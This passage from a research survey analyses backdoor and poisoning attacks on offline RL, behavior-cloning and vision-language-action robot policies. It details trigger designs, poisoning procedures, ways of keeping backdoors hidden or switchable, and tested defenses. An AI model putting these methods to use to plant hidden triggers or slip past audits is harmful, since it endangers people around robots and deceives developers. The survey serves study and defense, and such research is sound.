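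The comparison also casts some doubt on the original BAFFLE results. On HalfCheetah, Gong and colleagues found that a 20-step trigger reduced CQL's return from 4,700 to 1,710, but when Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack, the return fell only from 4,695 to 4,576. IQL and BCQ show the same discrepancy. For triggers at every tenth step, the two studies report similar CQL returns, 3,048 and 2,944. In the repeated experiment, 20 spaced triggers did more damage on HalfCheetah than 20 in a row, the opposite of the original finding. Continuous triggers still did more damage on Hopper. The advantage of a continuous trigger may therefore depend on the robot and on details of the implementation.

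### Which changes mattered

Zhao and colleagues also replaced one part of CS-GBA at a time, with CQL as the learner and a trigger at every tenth step. Choosing transitions at random instead of by TD error raised the triggered return on Walker2d from 452 to 2,972, which removed most of the attack's effect. On Hopper, the triggered return rose from 33 to 1,031.

Replacing the new trigger with BAFFLE's median trigger raised the Walker2d figure to 2,741. On Hopper, the median trigger was as damaging as the new one but cut the normal return from 1,941 to 978. Zhao and colleagues explain that median values are common in ordinary states, so the policy sometimes acts as if the trigger were present when it is not. This fits the view that a trigger must be rare as well as plausible.

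CS-GBA's small-step actions made less difference. Replacing them with actions from a return-minimizing policy, as in BAFFLE, gave a triggered return of 994 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the replacement actions lowered the triggered return to 2,281, compared with 2,873 for CS-GBA's own actions. On Hopper, they again halved the normal return.

A larger poisoning budget can make CS-GBA easier to notice. When it altered the 10% of transitions with the largest errors, CQL's normal return fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper. BAFFLE also altered 10% of transitions but left CQL's normal return on Walker2d at 3,402. The learner probably needs the transitions with the largest errors to learn ordinary walking, so overwriting too many of them damages normal behavior.

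Zhao and colleagues call CS-GBA stealthy because of these normal returns. They did not run activation clustering or any other detector on the poisoned data, so whether the triggers would escape detection is unknown. A defender who looked at pairs of variables might find the triggers, since they work by breaking a correlation that holds in the rest of the dataset.

### TrojanTO and Decision Transformers

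In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in Decision Transformer and two relatives, Graph Decision Transformer and Decision ConvFormer. They found that varying the reward recorded with the attacker's action had almost no effect on the backdoor's success. The reward enters these models only through the return-to-go, and they are trained to reproduce the recorded action whatever the reward.

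TrojanTO acts after training. The attacker modifies a finished model's parameters and then distributes the model, for example by uploading it to a public site. This requires write access to the model, which someone who can only edit a dataset does not have. The attacker does not need the original training data, only about ten trajectories, which they could collect by running the model a few times as if for a routine test.

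The published budget of 0.3% is these ten trajectories divided by 3,318, the average number of trajectories in the study's six datasets. TrojanTO leaves the original dataset unaltered, so this figure is not a poisoning rate in the same sense as BAFFLE's 10%.

The attacker's aim is also narrower. BAFFLE tries to lower the return, whereas TrojanTO tries to make the model output one exact action when the trigger appears. The attack combines three techniques:

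- The attacker discards short trajectories, which often end in failure and would teach the model bad habits.
- In each training batch, the attacker makes a copy and adds the trigger to one state in it. Training on the copy pushes the model toward the target action in that state, while training on the original batch preserves normal behavior.
- The attacker alternates between adjusting the trigger's values and adjusting the model, so that each adapts to the other. In the second half of training, only the model changes.

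Dai and colleagues presented the trigger at a single step in each test episode and counted the attack as successful if every component of the action came within a set distance of the target. Across six D4RL tasks, three models and three target actions, TrojanTO succeeded in 71.9% of episodes, and the models kept 91.4% of their normal performance. A version of BAFFLE that records a fixed target action succeeded in 36.9% of episodes, and the models kept 79.2% of their normal performance. Part of this difference arises because TrojanTO adjusts the model directly, while BAFFLE can influence it only through the data.

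The success rate depended heavily on the target action. When every component had to reach its maximum, TrojanTO succeeded in 97.9% of episodes and BAFFLE in 86.2%. When the components had to take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the rates fell to 55.0% and 11.2%. Making the car turn the wheel as far as possible is therefore easier than making it turn the wheel to a particular moderate angle. For these models, a dataset attack may be enough to cause the extreme action.

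The trigger's success also depended on which state variables it used. On HalfCheetah, a trigger in the first three variables succeeded in 91.5% of episodes, while one in variables 1, 10 and 14 never succeeded. Dai and colleagues tried using the model's gradients to pick good variables, but random choices worked better.

TrojanTO targets single actions, but triggering it repeatedly can also destroy performance. When the trigger was present for ten consecutive steps, the models kept 1.8% of their normal performance, compared with 55.8% under BAFFLE's backdoor.

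### Defenses against TrojanTO

Dai and colleagues tested several defenses on a Decision Transformer with the easiest target, the maximum action. Fine-tuning worked best. On HalfCheetah, training on ten clean trajectories for a tenth of the original training time reduced the attack's success rate to 4% with little loss of normal performance. BAFFLE's backdoors survived a similar amount of fine-tuning, possibly because BAFFLE shapes the policy throughout its training, whereas TrojanTO is itself a brief round of fine-tuning that a second round can undo.

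The two tests also measure different things. After fine-tuning, the model's action was still near the target but no longer close enough to count as a success. A nearly full turn of the steering wheel could still cause a crash, so the 4% may overstate how much of the danger fine-tuning removed.

Activation clustering detected nothing. Decision Transformer processes states, actions and returns-to-go as separate inputs, and its activations differ far more between these input types than between clean and triggered states. On HalfCheetah, one setting of the spectral method caught every triggered input with 3% false alarms, but the method caught almost none on Hopper or Walker2d. The defense by Bharti and colleagues usually blocked the backdoor but left the models with at most 16% of their normal performance.

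### A backdoor that a deletion request activates

Fine-tuning and detection both take place before deployment, and an attacker might be able to suppress the backdoor until afterward. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines BAFFLE's poisoned trajectories with camouflage trajectories, which contain the same trigger and equally high rewards but show the original, sensible actions. During training, the two sets pull the policy in opposite directions whenever the trigger appears, which keeps the backdoor weak. The attacker then asks the data provider to delete the camouflage, as privacy law may allow. Once the provider removes the camouflage's influence from the policy, nothing counteracts the poisoned trajectories and the backdoor grows stronger.

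The attack works only if the provider agrees to delete one batch of a contributor's trajectories while keeping another. Deleting everything the contributor supplied would remove the poisoned trajectories too. The camouflage is also imperfect. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger reduced the return by 26.0% before any deletion. Wang and colleagues recommend auditing a policy before and after a provider removes data from it, because the first audit's result may no longer hold.

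## Poisoned demonstrations in behavior cloning

Most of the backdoors planted in offline RL datasets included false rewards. Plain behavior cloning ignores rewards, so an attacker can influence the learned policy only through the observations and recorded actions.

### How a cloned policy treats bad examples

Behavior cloning has no value estimate for discounting bad actions. If a driving log contains a hard turn into the curb, an offline RL algorithm may learn from an unaltered penalty that the turn was a mistake. A cloned policy is trained to imitate the turn as if it were correct, and only examples of different actions in similar states offset its influence.

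Suppose 100 rows of a driving dataset show nearly the same stretch of road. In 90 of them the steering wheel is straight, and in the other 10 an attacker has changed the angle to 30 degrees. A policy trained on squared error learns the average, 3 degrees. A policy that assigns probabilities to separate actions learns to turn about 10% of the time. In both cases, the unaltered rows dilute the attack. If the attacker also adds a trigger to the 10 altered rows, the policy can distinguish them from the rest and learn to turn the full 30 degrees whenever the trigger appears.

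Plain behavior cloning counts every row equally, but some variants give each demonstration a weight. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) uses such weights to exclude adversarial demonstrations. Behavior cloning can also benefit from having no value estimate to corrupt, since BAFFLE's false rewards may explain why four other learners lost more performance than it did.

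### Demonstrations with altered actions

The direct way to poison a demonstration is to record the wrong action. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) describes the size of such an attack by the share of trajectories altered and the share of steps altered within each one. The share of steps can be small, since a few wrong actions in important states may be enough to make the learner fail.

In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. They altered five demonstrations, or 10% of the total. In each, they placed an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the camera's view and changed a short segment of the actions so that the arm dropped an item while lifting it. An industrial arm will not execute movements that exceed its limits on speed, torque or joint position,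 so the attacker has to choose a wrong movement within those limits. A safety filter that checks only those limits would therefore not prevent the drop.

| Task and arm | Task completed, no trigger | Attack succeeded, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Color sorting, FANUC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Color sorting, xArm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing, FANUC | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Machinery boxing, xArm | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

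Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning did not harm normal performance, but they report no results for a policy trained on clean demonstrations, so the 8 out of 10 result might be normal for that task or a sign of damage. Fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove the backdoor, which still worked in three or four of five trials.

A trigger can also be a movement. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the paths of two other cars as the trigger, for example when both pass the victim at the same moment. To activate it, the attacker needs only two cars and drivers, with no access to the victim's camera. The researchers poisoned 10% of the trajectories for MetaDrive, a driving simulator, by recording a sudden left turn as the victim's response. The table shows how often a cloned policy failed to reach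 its destination safely over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Clean data | Poisoned data, no trigger | Poisoned data, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 33% | 90% |
| Medium | 42% | 45% | 71% |
| Hard | 25% | 35% | 31% |

On the hard task, the trigger made no difference to the cloned policy. COptiDICE, an offline RL algorithm that drove better on clean data, failed in every triggered episode on all three tasks. The cloned policy's lower failure rate is weak evidence of robustness, because a policy that has learned the task poorly may also learn the backdoor poorly. On the easy task, poisoning also cut the cloned policy's average reward without the trigger from 211 to 95, which a developer would notice.

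Chen and colleagues found that a poisoned car also tended to turn left when traffic only resembled the trigger, such as one car passing instead of two. They added an equal number of trajectories showing the correct response to such traffic. This reduced failure rates in similar traffic from 78–100% to 9–13% on the medium and hard tasks. An attacker may therefore have to supply good demonstrations along with the bad ones to keep the backdoor hidden.

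### Whether a reviewer would notice

Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* that inspection easily detects dangerous demonstrations inserted directly into a dataset. This is probably true of a demonstration in which a car swerves off an empty road. It is less obviously true of one in which a robot arm drops a screw, because human operators drop things too, and a reviewer would have to notice that the drops happen whenever a certain object is on the table.

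Rathbun and colleagues' own attack avoids the problem by supplying recordings of safe behavior and changing only the video frames, too slightly for a person to see. It targets developers who feed recordings to a world model, a program that predicts or generates further robot experience from them. The altered frames cause the world model to produce dangerous demonstrations or misleading predictions, which then enter the training data. The attack planted a working backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the researchers offer only a proof of concept for policies that learn from demonstrations. The attacker also needs to compute gradients through the developer's world model, which is realistic mainly when that model is public.

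### Clean-label poisoning

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to observations where the demonstrator really took the attacker's target action, so the recorded actions are all correct. In a driving log, the attacker might add a small red square to images where the driver accelerated on a clear road. If the policy learns to associate the square with accelerating, showing the square at a red light could make the car run the light.

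Clean-label poisoning restricts the attacker to actions that the demonstrations already contain. The target action has to be right in some states and harmful in others, as accelerating is. The network is also less likely to learn the trigger, because the clear road in a clean-label row may be enough to predict the acceleration. When an attacker has altered the action, it doesn't fit the road conditions, and only the trigger predicts it.

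Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, showed that an attacker could poison training data without editing the dataset. In the CARLA simulator, they placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights that showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. An honest person labeled every light correctly, and a network trained to recognize the lights learned to rely partly on the animals. Patel and colleagues then switched the pictures. With billboards at 3 of the town's 37 lights, accuracy fell from 98% to 77%, and with billboards at all 37 it fell to 34%.

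That network classified traffic lights and did not choose driving actions. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) likewise concerns a component that predicts where other road users will go. Kalra appears to have been the first to apply clean-label poisoning to a cloned policy. Kalra also claims to be the first to study dataset poisoning in imitation learning, but earlier work, including Dasgupta's, studied it using altered actions.

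### The Car Racing experiment

Kalra used Car Racing, a simple game in which a policy sees a 96-by-96-pixel color image of the track and chooses one of five actions: do nothing, gas, turn left, turn right or brake. The demonstrations came from an agent trained for a million steps with online reinforcement learning. The trigger was a solid red patch in the top-left corner, 3 pixels by 3, or about 0.1% of the image. Kalra added it only to observations labeled "gas", then used behavior cloning to train a small image-processing network on the poisoned demonstrations.

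The control rate is the share of patched observations for which the policy chooses gas. In two sets of runs with no poisoning, it was 22% and 31%. Poisoning 5% of the gas observations, which make up 2.31% of the whole dataset, raised it to about 100%, and it stayed there at higher poisoning rates.

Reward without the trigger stayed close to normal until the attacker had poisoned 70% to 80% of the gas observations, or about a third of the dataset, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra attributes the collapse to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that when every gas observation contains the patch, the policy has no examples of accelerating without it, so it may hardly accelerate on an ordinary track.

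Less conspicuous triggers worked almost as well. With 5% of the gas observations poisoned, a patch of fixed random noise gave a control rate of 80%, compared with 96% for the red patch in the same test. A patch that slightly brightened the underlying pixels reached 88% in a separate test. Both patches' control rates rose to nearly 100% when Kalra poisoned 20% to 25% of the gas observations. Patches larger than about 5 by 5 pixels were no more effective.

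These results come from one game, one target action and demonstrations by a program. Kalra added the patch digitally, in the same place each time. A real sticker could be harder to learn because it would appear to change in size and position as the car moved.

### Choosing when to show the trigger

Pressing the gas on a straight road does little harm, whereas pressing it in a sharp bend can send the car off the track. Kalra therefore tested a rule for choosing the moment. It uses the entropy of the policy's output,

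H = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

summed over the five actions. Entropy is low when the policy puts almost all its probability on one action. The attacker shows the trigger when the entropy is below a threshold and the policy is about to choose something other than gas. Low entropy suggests that only one action is suitable, so forcing a different one is likely to do damage.

Kalra allowed the attacker 100 triggered steps per episode and set the threshold at 0.005, which means the policy gives one action a probability above 99.9%. The policies were trained on data in which 5% of the gas observations were poisoned. The table shows average rewards over 100 episodes.

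| Trigger | Not shown | 100 random steps | 100 low-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Depending on timing, the red patch caused either a loss of less than 5% or a complete failure. For the noise patch, the loss was about a third. The red patch's average of −4,732 has a standard error of 1,179, which implies a very large spread between episodes, and a few disastrous ones may account for much of it.

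The comparison doesn't show how much entropy itself contributed, because random triggers sometimes appear when the policy was going to press the gas anyway, and the entropy rule never places them at those steps. A fairer baseline would choose at random among the steps where the policy preferred another action.

The rule also requires more access than the backdoor alone, because the attacker has to read the policy's action probabilities at every step and change the image before the policy acts. An attacker who can only place a roadside sign cannot do this, but could achieve something similar by putting the sign at a sharp bend.

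### Why a few wrong actions can ruin an episode

Random triggers in Car Racing did little damage because the car usually recovered. When a policy cannot recover, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this compounding error as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. The demonstrations show an expert driving in the lane, so the policy has few or no examples of what to do once the car has left it. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further away.

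Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, its loss over an episode of H steps can grow in proportion to εH², as *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) recounts. To see where the square comes from, suppose each step earns one point and a mistake forfeits every point from that step on. A mistake at the first step costs H points, one at the second costs H − 1, and so on. The expected loss is at most

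ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2.

With an error rate of 0.1%, this comes to about 5 points in an episode of 100 steps and about 20 in an episode of 200. If the policy could recover after one step, the loss would be εH, or 0.1 and 0.2 points. For discounted returns, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) concludes that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

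More clean demonstrations normally reduce ε and therefore the loss. They help less against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, because the number of poisoned examples grows too. A backdoor attacker can also use the trigger to cause errors on demand, and can use the entropy rule to find the states where one error does the most damage.

### When errors do not compound

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and several conditions prevent it. The simplest is a task that tolerates small errors, such as driving on a wide, straight road. Another is a dataset that includes recoveries. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists adding noise while collecting demonstrations among the known remedies. The noise pushes the demonstrator slightly off course, so the recording also shows how to return.

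According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors tend to compound less when actions are discrete, and Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the training loss can eliminate the harmful dependence on episode length. These results assume that the policy makes few errors in the states the expert visits, and they do not protect a poisoned policy from its trigger. In Car Racing, which has five discrete actions, the poisoned policy still failed when the trigger appeared at the wrong moments.

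Errors can grow much faster in continuous control, such as setting the joint angles of a robot arm. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that they can grow as fast as 2^H. Many robot policies use action chunking, predicting k actions at once and carrying them out before predicting again. If the policy fits the whole chunk well, the bound falls to (k + 1)^(H/k). With k = 8, the error then grows by a factor of at most about 1.3 per step instead of 2.

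Chunking could also help an attacker, because a trigger that is visible when the policy predicts a chunk may affect all k actions, even if it disappears a moment later. Zhang and colleagues used a chunking policy in their robot arm experiment, but they did not vary the chunk length or how long the trigger was visible.

Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into a sequence of actions, also carry out several actions before predicting again. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked a diffusion policy and four other types of cloned policy by slightly altering the camera images after training. The training data were clean, so the results do not show how easily poisoned demonstrations would plant a backdoor in a diffusion policy.

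## Poisoned demonstrations for robot models that take images and language

Most of the cloned policies in the previous section learned a single task. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can learn many tasks and uses a written instruction to select one. Developers usually train these models by behavior cloning, so the same kind of attack works on them. Attackers can also put a trigger in two new places, the instruction and the robot's joint readings.

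### From images and words to movements

A VLA model that controls a robot arm receives one or more camera images, an instruction such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and often the current angles of the arm's joints. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical output as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it is open or closed. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model predicts the next action.

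OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 steps and predicts the numbers one after another, much as a language model predicts words. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight actions at once, while π0 and π0.5 refine random noise into a sequence of actions. These sequences, called action chunks, let the arm make several movements each time a large, slow model runs.

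Developers typically fine-tune a pre-trained VLA model on demonstrations recorded where the robot will work, rather than training one from scratch, according to *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). These datasets are small. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark in most of these studies, has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and the Spatial suite has 500 demonstrations. The real-robot experiments below used between 50 and about 200 demonstrations per task. Poisoning 1% of the data can therefore mean altering five demonstrations or fewer, which a single contributor to a pooled dataset could supply.

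### Causing any failure

The easiest effect to produce is failure of any kind. BadVLA causes failure with a visual trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a red mug. When Li and colleagues tested it on three models in LIBERO, the robot failed in 98% to 100% of triggered episodes on average.

This measure counts every failure, including those the model would have made without a backdoor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a trigger object in front of models that had no backdoor. On the Long suite, OpenVLA failed in 56% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 8%. A 90% failure rate is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack on OpenVLA-OFT than on OpenVLA.

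TabVLA has the narrower effect of making the gripper open. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a red dot in the image triggered this in 88% of episodes, and the word "carefully" in the instruction did so in 95%. On a real arm, the attack succeeded in only 20% of trials.

Guo and colleagues argue that objects make unreliable triggers because lighting, viewpoint and background change their appearance. Their attack, State Backdoor, uses the angles of the arm's joints at the start of a task instead. A technician who services the arm could set this pose, and nothing unusual would appear in the camera image. The attacker prepares the data as follows:

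1. The attacker generates 50 small shifts from the normal starting pose.
2. A stand-in model scores each shift by how well the model learns the wrong actions, how well it keeps the right ones and how far the pose has moved. The attacker does not need to know which model the victim will use.
3. The attacker keeps the best shifts, blends them, adds random variation and repeats the process for 300 rounds.
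4. The attacker writes the best shift into the selected demonstrations and reverses the sign of every recorded action, so a movement to the left becomes a movement to the right.

Reversed actions worked better than random ones because they follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn. With random actions, SmolVLA, a small VLA model, completed 69% to 79% of normal tasks, and the attack succeeded in 68% to 76% of triggered trials. With reversed actions, both figures were about 90%.

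Guo and colleagues tested five tasks on a low-cost, 3D-printed arm, poisoning 10% of the 100 demonstrations for each task. Two of the five models, ACT and a diffusion policy, are imitation-learning methods that take no language input in their original form. The table gives the results for picking up a block and placing it in a bin.

| Model | Normal success, clean data | Normal success, poisoned data | Failure with State Backdoor's trigger | Failure with BadVLA's trigger |
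|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 80.4% | 78.6% | 98.3% | 63.9% |
| Diffusion policy | 87.2% | 86.4% | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| SmolVLA | 91.0% | 87.8% | 91.7% | 66.8% |
| π0 | 100.0% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 73.1% |
| OpenVLA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 95.2% | 66.2% |

State Backdoor caused failure in 90% to 98% of triggered trials across all five tasks and lowered normal success by at most 3.7 percentage points. Because 100 trials can produce only whole percentages, the figures with decimals may be averages over several rounds of trials.

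In simulation, State Backdoor had no clear advantage over BadVLA. On LIBERO's Long suite, the poisoned ACT policy completed 48.3% of normal episodes, so it failed in 51.7%. With the trigger, the reported failure rate was lower, at 45.7%. The trigger therefore did no harm there, unless Guo and colleagues excluded failures that would have happened anyway.

### Choosing how the robot fails

A backdoor is harder to notice if it makes a robot commit what seem to be ordinary mistakes, such as closing its gripper slightly too early, than if it reverses every movement. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that produces four such mistakes, each with its own trigger phrase at the start of the instruction.

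| Failure | What the arm does | Trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Early close | closes the gripper before reaching the object | "From the robot's perspective," |
| Grasp deviation | closes the gripper to one side of the object | "Based on the task description," |
| Early open | drops the object on the way to its destination | "Based on how the objects are arranged," |
| Release deviation | puts the object down beside its destination | "With the desired result in mind," |

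Liu and colleagues made the poisoned demonstrations by replaying successful ones, changing the few actions that cause the mistake, and recording the result. An attack counts as successful only if the gripper opens or closes near the position the attacker chose.

Ordinary training on these demonstrations can fail to plant the backdoor because so few of the actions are altered. In one example, the trigger phrase is present for the whole demonstration, but only 23 actions differ from the original. Since the phrase appears mostly with correct actions, the model may learn to ignore it.

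TrapVLA therefore adds a term to the training objective. For each step, let Δa be the poisoned action minus the original one, and let Δâ be the model's output with the trigger phrase minus its output without it. Where the two demonstrations differ, the new term penalizes

‖Δa − Δâ‖₁,

so the phrase has to change the model's output by the right amount. Where they agree, the term penalizes any change larger than a small tolerance. A person who supplies only data cannot add this term.

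The next table compares TrapVLA with ordinary training on data containing the same kind of trigger. It gives averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model and training | Normal success | Early close | Grasp deviation | Early open | Release deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary | 92% | 6% | 82% | 1% | 84% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, TrapVLA | 95% | 94% | 97% | 98% | 95% |
| π0.5, ordinary | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 92% |
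| π0.5, TrapVLA | 91% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 93% |

Without any attack, both models completed about 97% of normal episodes. On OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary training taught the model to grasp or release in the wrong place but almost never at the wrong time. On π0.5, ordinary training worked nearly as well as TrapVLA, so an attacker who could alter only the data would be at little disadvantage. Liu and colleagues suggest that π0.5's separate component for generating actions explains the difference between the models.

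The paper does not give the share of poisoned data in these experiments. In a separate test of early close on OpenVLA-OFT under ordinary training, adding more poisoned data did not reliably strengthen the attack. It succeeded in 69% of episodes with 10% of the data poisoned, 82% with 30%, only 10% with 50% and 93% with 90%.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real robot arm with 50 demonstrations for each of two tasks, moving an eggplant and moving a cup. With each trigger, the chosen failure occurred in 93% to 100% of 30 trials. Without a trigger, the poisoned model succeeded 93% of the time with the eggplant, compared with 97% for a clean model, and both models succeeded every time with the cup. The real-arm comparison omits ordinary training with the phrase present throughout, so it is unclear whether the additional training term was necessary there.

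### Making the robot carry out another task

An attacker may want the robot to complete a different task from the one in the instruction. This is harder than causing a failure, because the arm has to approach, grasp, carry and release an object correctly despite a conflicting instruction.

Li and colleagues' attack, BackdoorVLA, adds an object to the scene, such as a popcorn container, and the phrase "\*magic\*" to the instruction. It also replaces the demonstrator's movements with a sequence the attacker chose. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations.

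| Model | Normal success | Chosen task completed, average | Chosen task completed, Long suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88% | 75% | 19% |
| SpatialVLA | 61% | 52% | 21% |
| π0-fast | 76% | 48% | 44% |

The 43% figure for π0-fast in the introduction to *AttackVLA* appears to come from a different set of runs. Success was lower on the Long suite, and Li and colleagues think this is because there were too few poisoned demonstrations to cover the variety of tasks.

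Using both triggers was less effective than using the phrase alone. Averaged over the three models, the attack succeeded in 67% of episodes with the phrase, 46% with the object and 58% with both. On the Goal suite with OpenVLA, it succeeded in every episode with the phrase and in 5% with the object. A phrase may be easier to learn because it always has the same form, whereas an object's appearance changes as the arm and camera move. But to use a phrase, the attacker has to alter the instruction, and a user might notice the word "\*magic\*".

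Li and colleagues tested two backdoored π0-fast models on a real Franka arm. The normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. When the trigger was present, they trained one model to put a piece of fried chicken in the trash and the other to put it on the plate. The models completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials with the trigger and the normal task in 60% of trials without it.

Sparse Poison, Huang and colleagues' attack, needs fewer poisoned demonstrations but more control. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, they replaced five of the 500 demonstrations. In the new ones, the arm picks up a cup and places it on a plate, although the instruction names another object. The cup is also the trigger. The attack has three stages:

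1. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the cup's surface pattern, size and position. The aim is to draw the model's attention to the cup and away from the object in the instruction, and to move its predicted actions toward the attacker's task.
2. The attacker fine-tunes two small sets of additional weights. Clean demonstrations change one set and poisoned demonstrations change the other, so that 495 clean demonstrations do not overwhelm the five poisoned ones. If an update for the backdoor would harm normal behavior, the attacker adjusts its direction.
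3. The attacker merges both sets into the model's ordinary weights, leaving no separate component for a defender to find or remove.

With 1% of demonstrations poisoned, this version of OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered episodes and the normal task in 95.2% of episodes without the trigger, averaged over the four suites. GoBA, an earlier attack, also uses an object as its trigger and leaves the instruction unchanged.

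| Model | Normal success, clean model | Normal success, Sparse Poison | Chosen task, Sparse Poison | Chosen task, BackdoorVLA | Chosen task, GoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 91.1% | 78.3% | 17.9% | 13.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 93.2% | 80.3% | 16.6% | 13.9% |

Huang and colleagues took the figures for clean models from published evaluations, which may have used different test procedures, so the small losses in normal success are approximate.

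The older attacks still caused many failures. On the Goal suite with OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA made the robot fail its instructed task in 94.2% of triggered episodes, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. On the Spatial suite, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object under every attack. It often failed between lifting the cup and releasing it under GoBA, while under BackdoorVLA it often released the cup but did not leave it standing on the plate.

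The comparison favors Sparse Poison on OpenVLA-OFT because its fine-tuning started from a model that had already learned the normal LIBERO tasks, while the other two attacks started from the original OpenVLA weights. BackdoorVLA did much better in Li and colleagues' own tests on OpenVLA, completing the chosen task in 61% of episodes with 2% of demonstrations poisoned. The attacks had different targets and test procedures, so the drop to 10.6% at 1% can't be attributed to fewer poisoned demonstrations alone.

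Most of Sparse Poison's advantage seems to come from its trigger design. Replacing the adjusted cup with an ordinary one reduced success on the Spatial suite from 86.4% to 20.4%. Keeping the adjusted cup but using a single set of additional weights reduced it only to 68.8%. An attacker who could supply only data might therefore design a trigger for a public model and publish a few demonstrations that contain it. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because their attacker always controlled the fine-tuning.

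They also tested Sparse Poison with π0.5 on a real arm. Each of four tasks had 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, and the trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. In 80 triggered trials, the arm placed the cup on a plate 46 times (57.5%) and failed the instructed task 72 times (90%). Without the cup, the poisoned model completed the normal task in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a clean model, so it would have failed about 40% of the time even without the trigger.

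### A backdoor with an off switch

An attacker might want to hide a backdoor during an inspection even if its physical trigger is present. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines State Backdoor's starting pose with one of two words in the instruction. With the robot in that pose, "[DISRUPT]" causes a wrong movement and "[RESTORE]" leaves its behavior normal.

The attack poisons 20% of the demonstrations. Half of these pair the pose and the first word with wrong actions, and the other half pair the pose and the second word with the original actions. The second half works like the camouflage trajectories in UBA-ORL, but here the attacker can turn the backdoor on and off at will. Another version also requires a noise pattern in the image.

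On two datasets from a real arm, SmolVLA's predictions matched the wrong movement 63% to 71% of the time with "[DISRUPT]" and never with "[RESTORE]". These figures are weaker evidence than the others because Syeda and Elmahallawy scored only the first predicted action on 100 recorded frames, without running the robot. Their demonstration on a physical arm used a script rather than a poisoned model.

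### Which attacks need only altered data

Every attack here alters the demonstrations, but some also require the attacker to run the training.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabVLA | mark in the image or word | gripper opens | data |
| State Backdoor | starting pose | any failure | data |
| BackdoorVLA | object and phrase | chosen task | data |
| Backdoor with an off switch | starting pose and word, with or without image noise | wrong movement | data |
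| BadVLA | patch or object | any failure | data and training |
| TrapVLA | phrase | chosen kind of failure | data and training |
| Sparse Poison | specially designed object | chosen task | data and training |

Published descriptions of BadVLA conflict. Li and colleagues class it as data poisoning, whereas Guo and colleagues say it requires access to the training pipeline, and Syeda and Elmahallawy list it as white-box. Huang and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that separates the model's visual features. Someone who only publishes a dataset cannot make the developer follow this procedure, so BadVLA belongs with attacks in which the attacker controls training.

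This difference affects what a low poisoning rate achieves. In a data-only attack, it makes the altered demonstrations harder to find. An attacker who trains the model and distributes it does not have to show anyone the demonstrations, so for Sparse Poison, using only five altered demonstrations mainly saves the work of recording more and helps preserve normal performance.

### Defenses

Huang and colleagues tried to weaken their backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite by training the model further on clean data and by degrading the camera images.

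| Defense | Attacker's task completed | Normal success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
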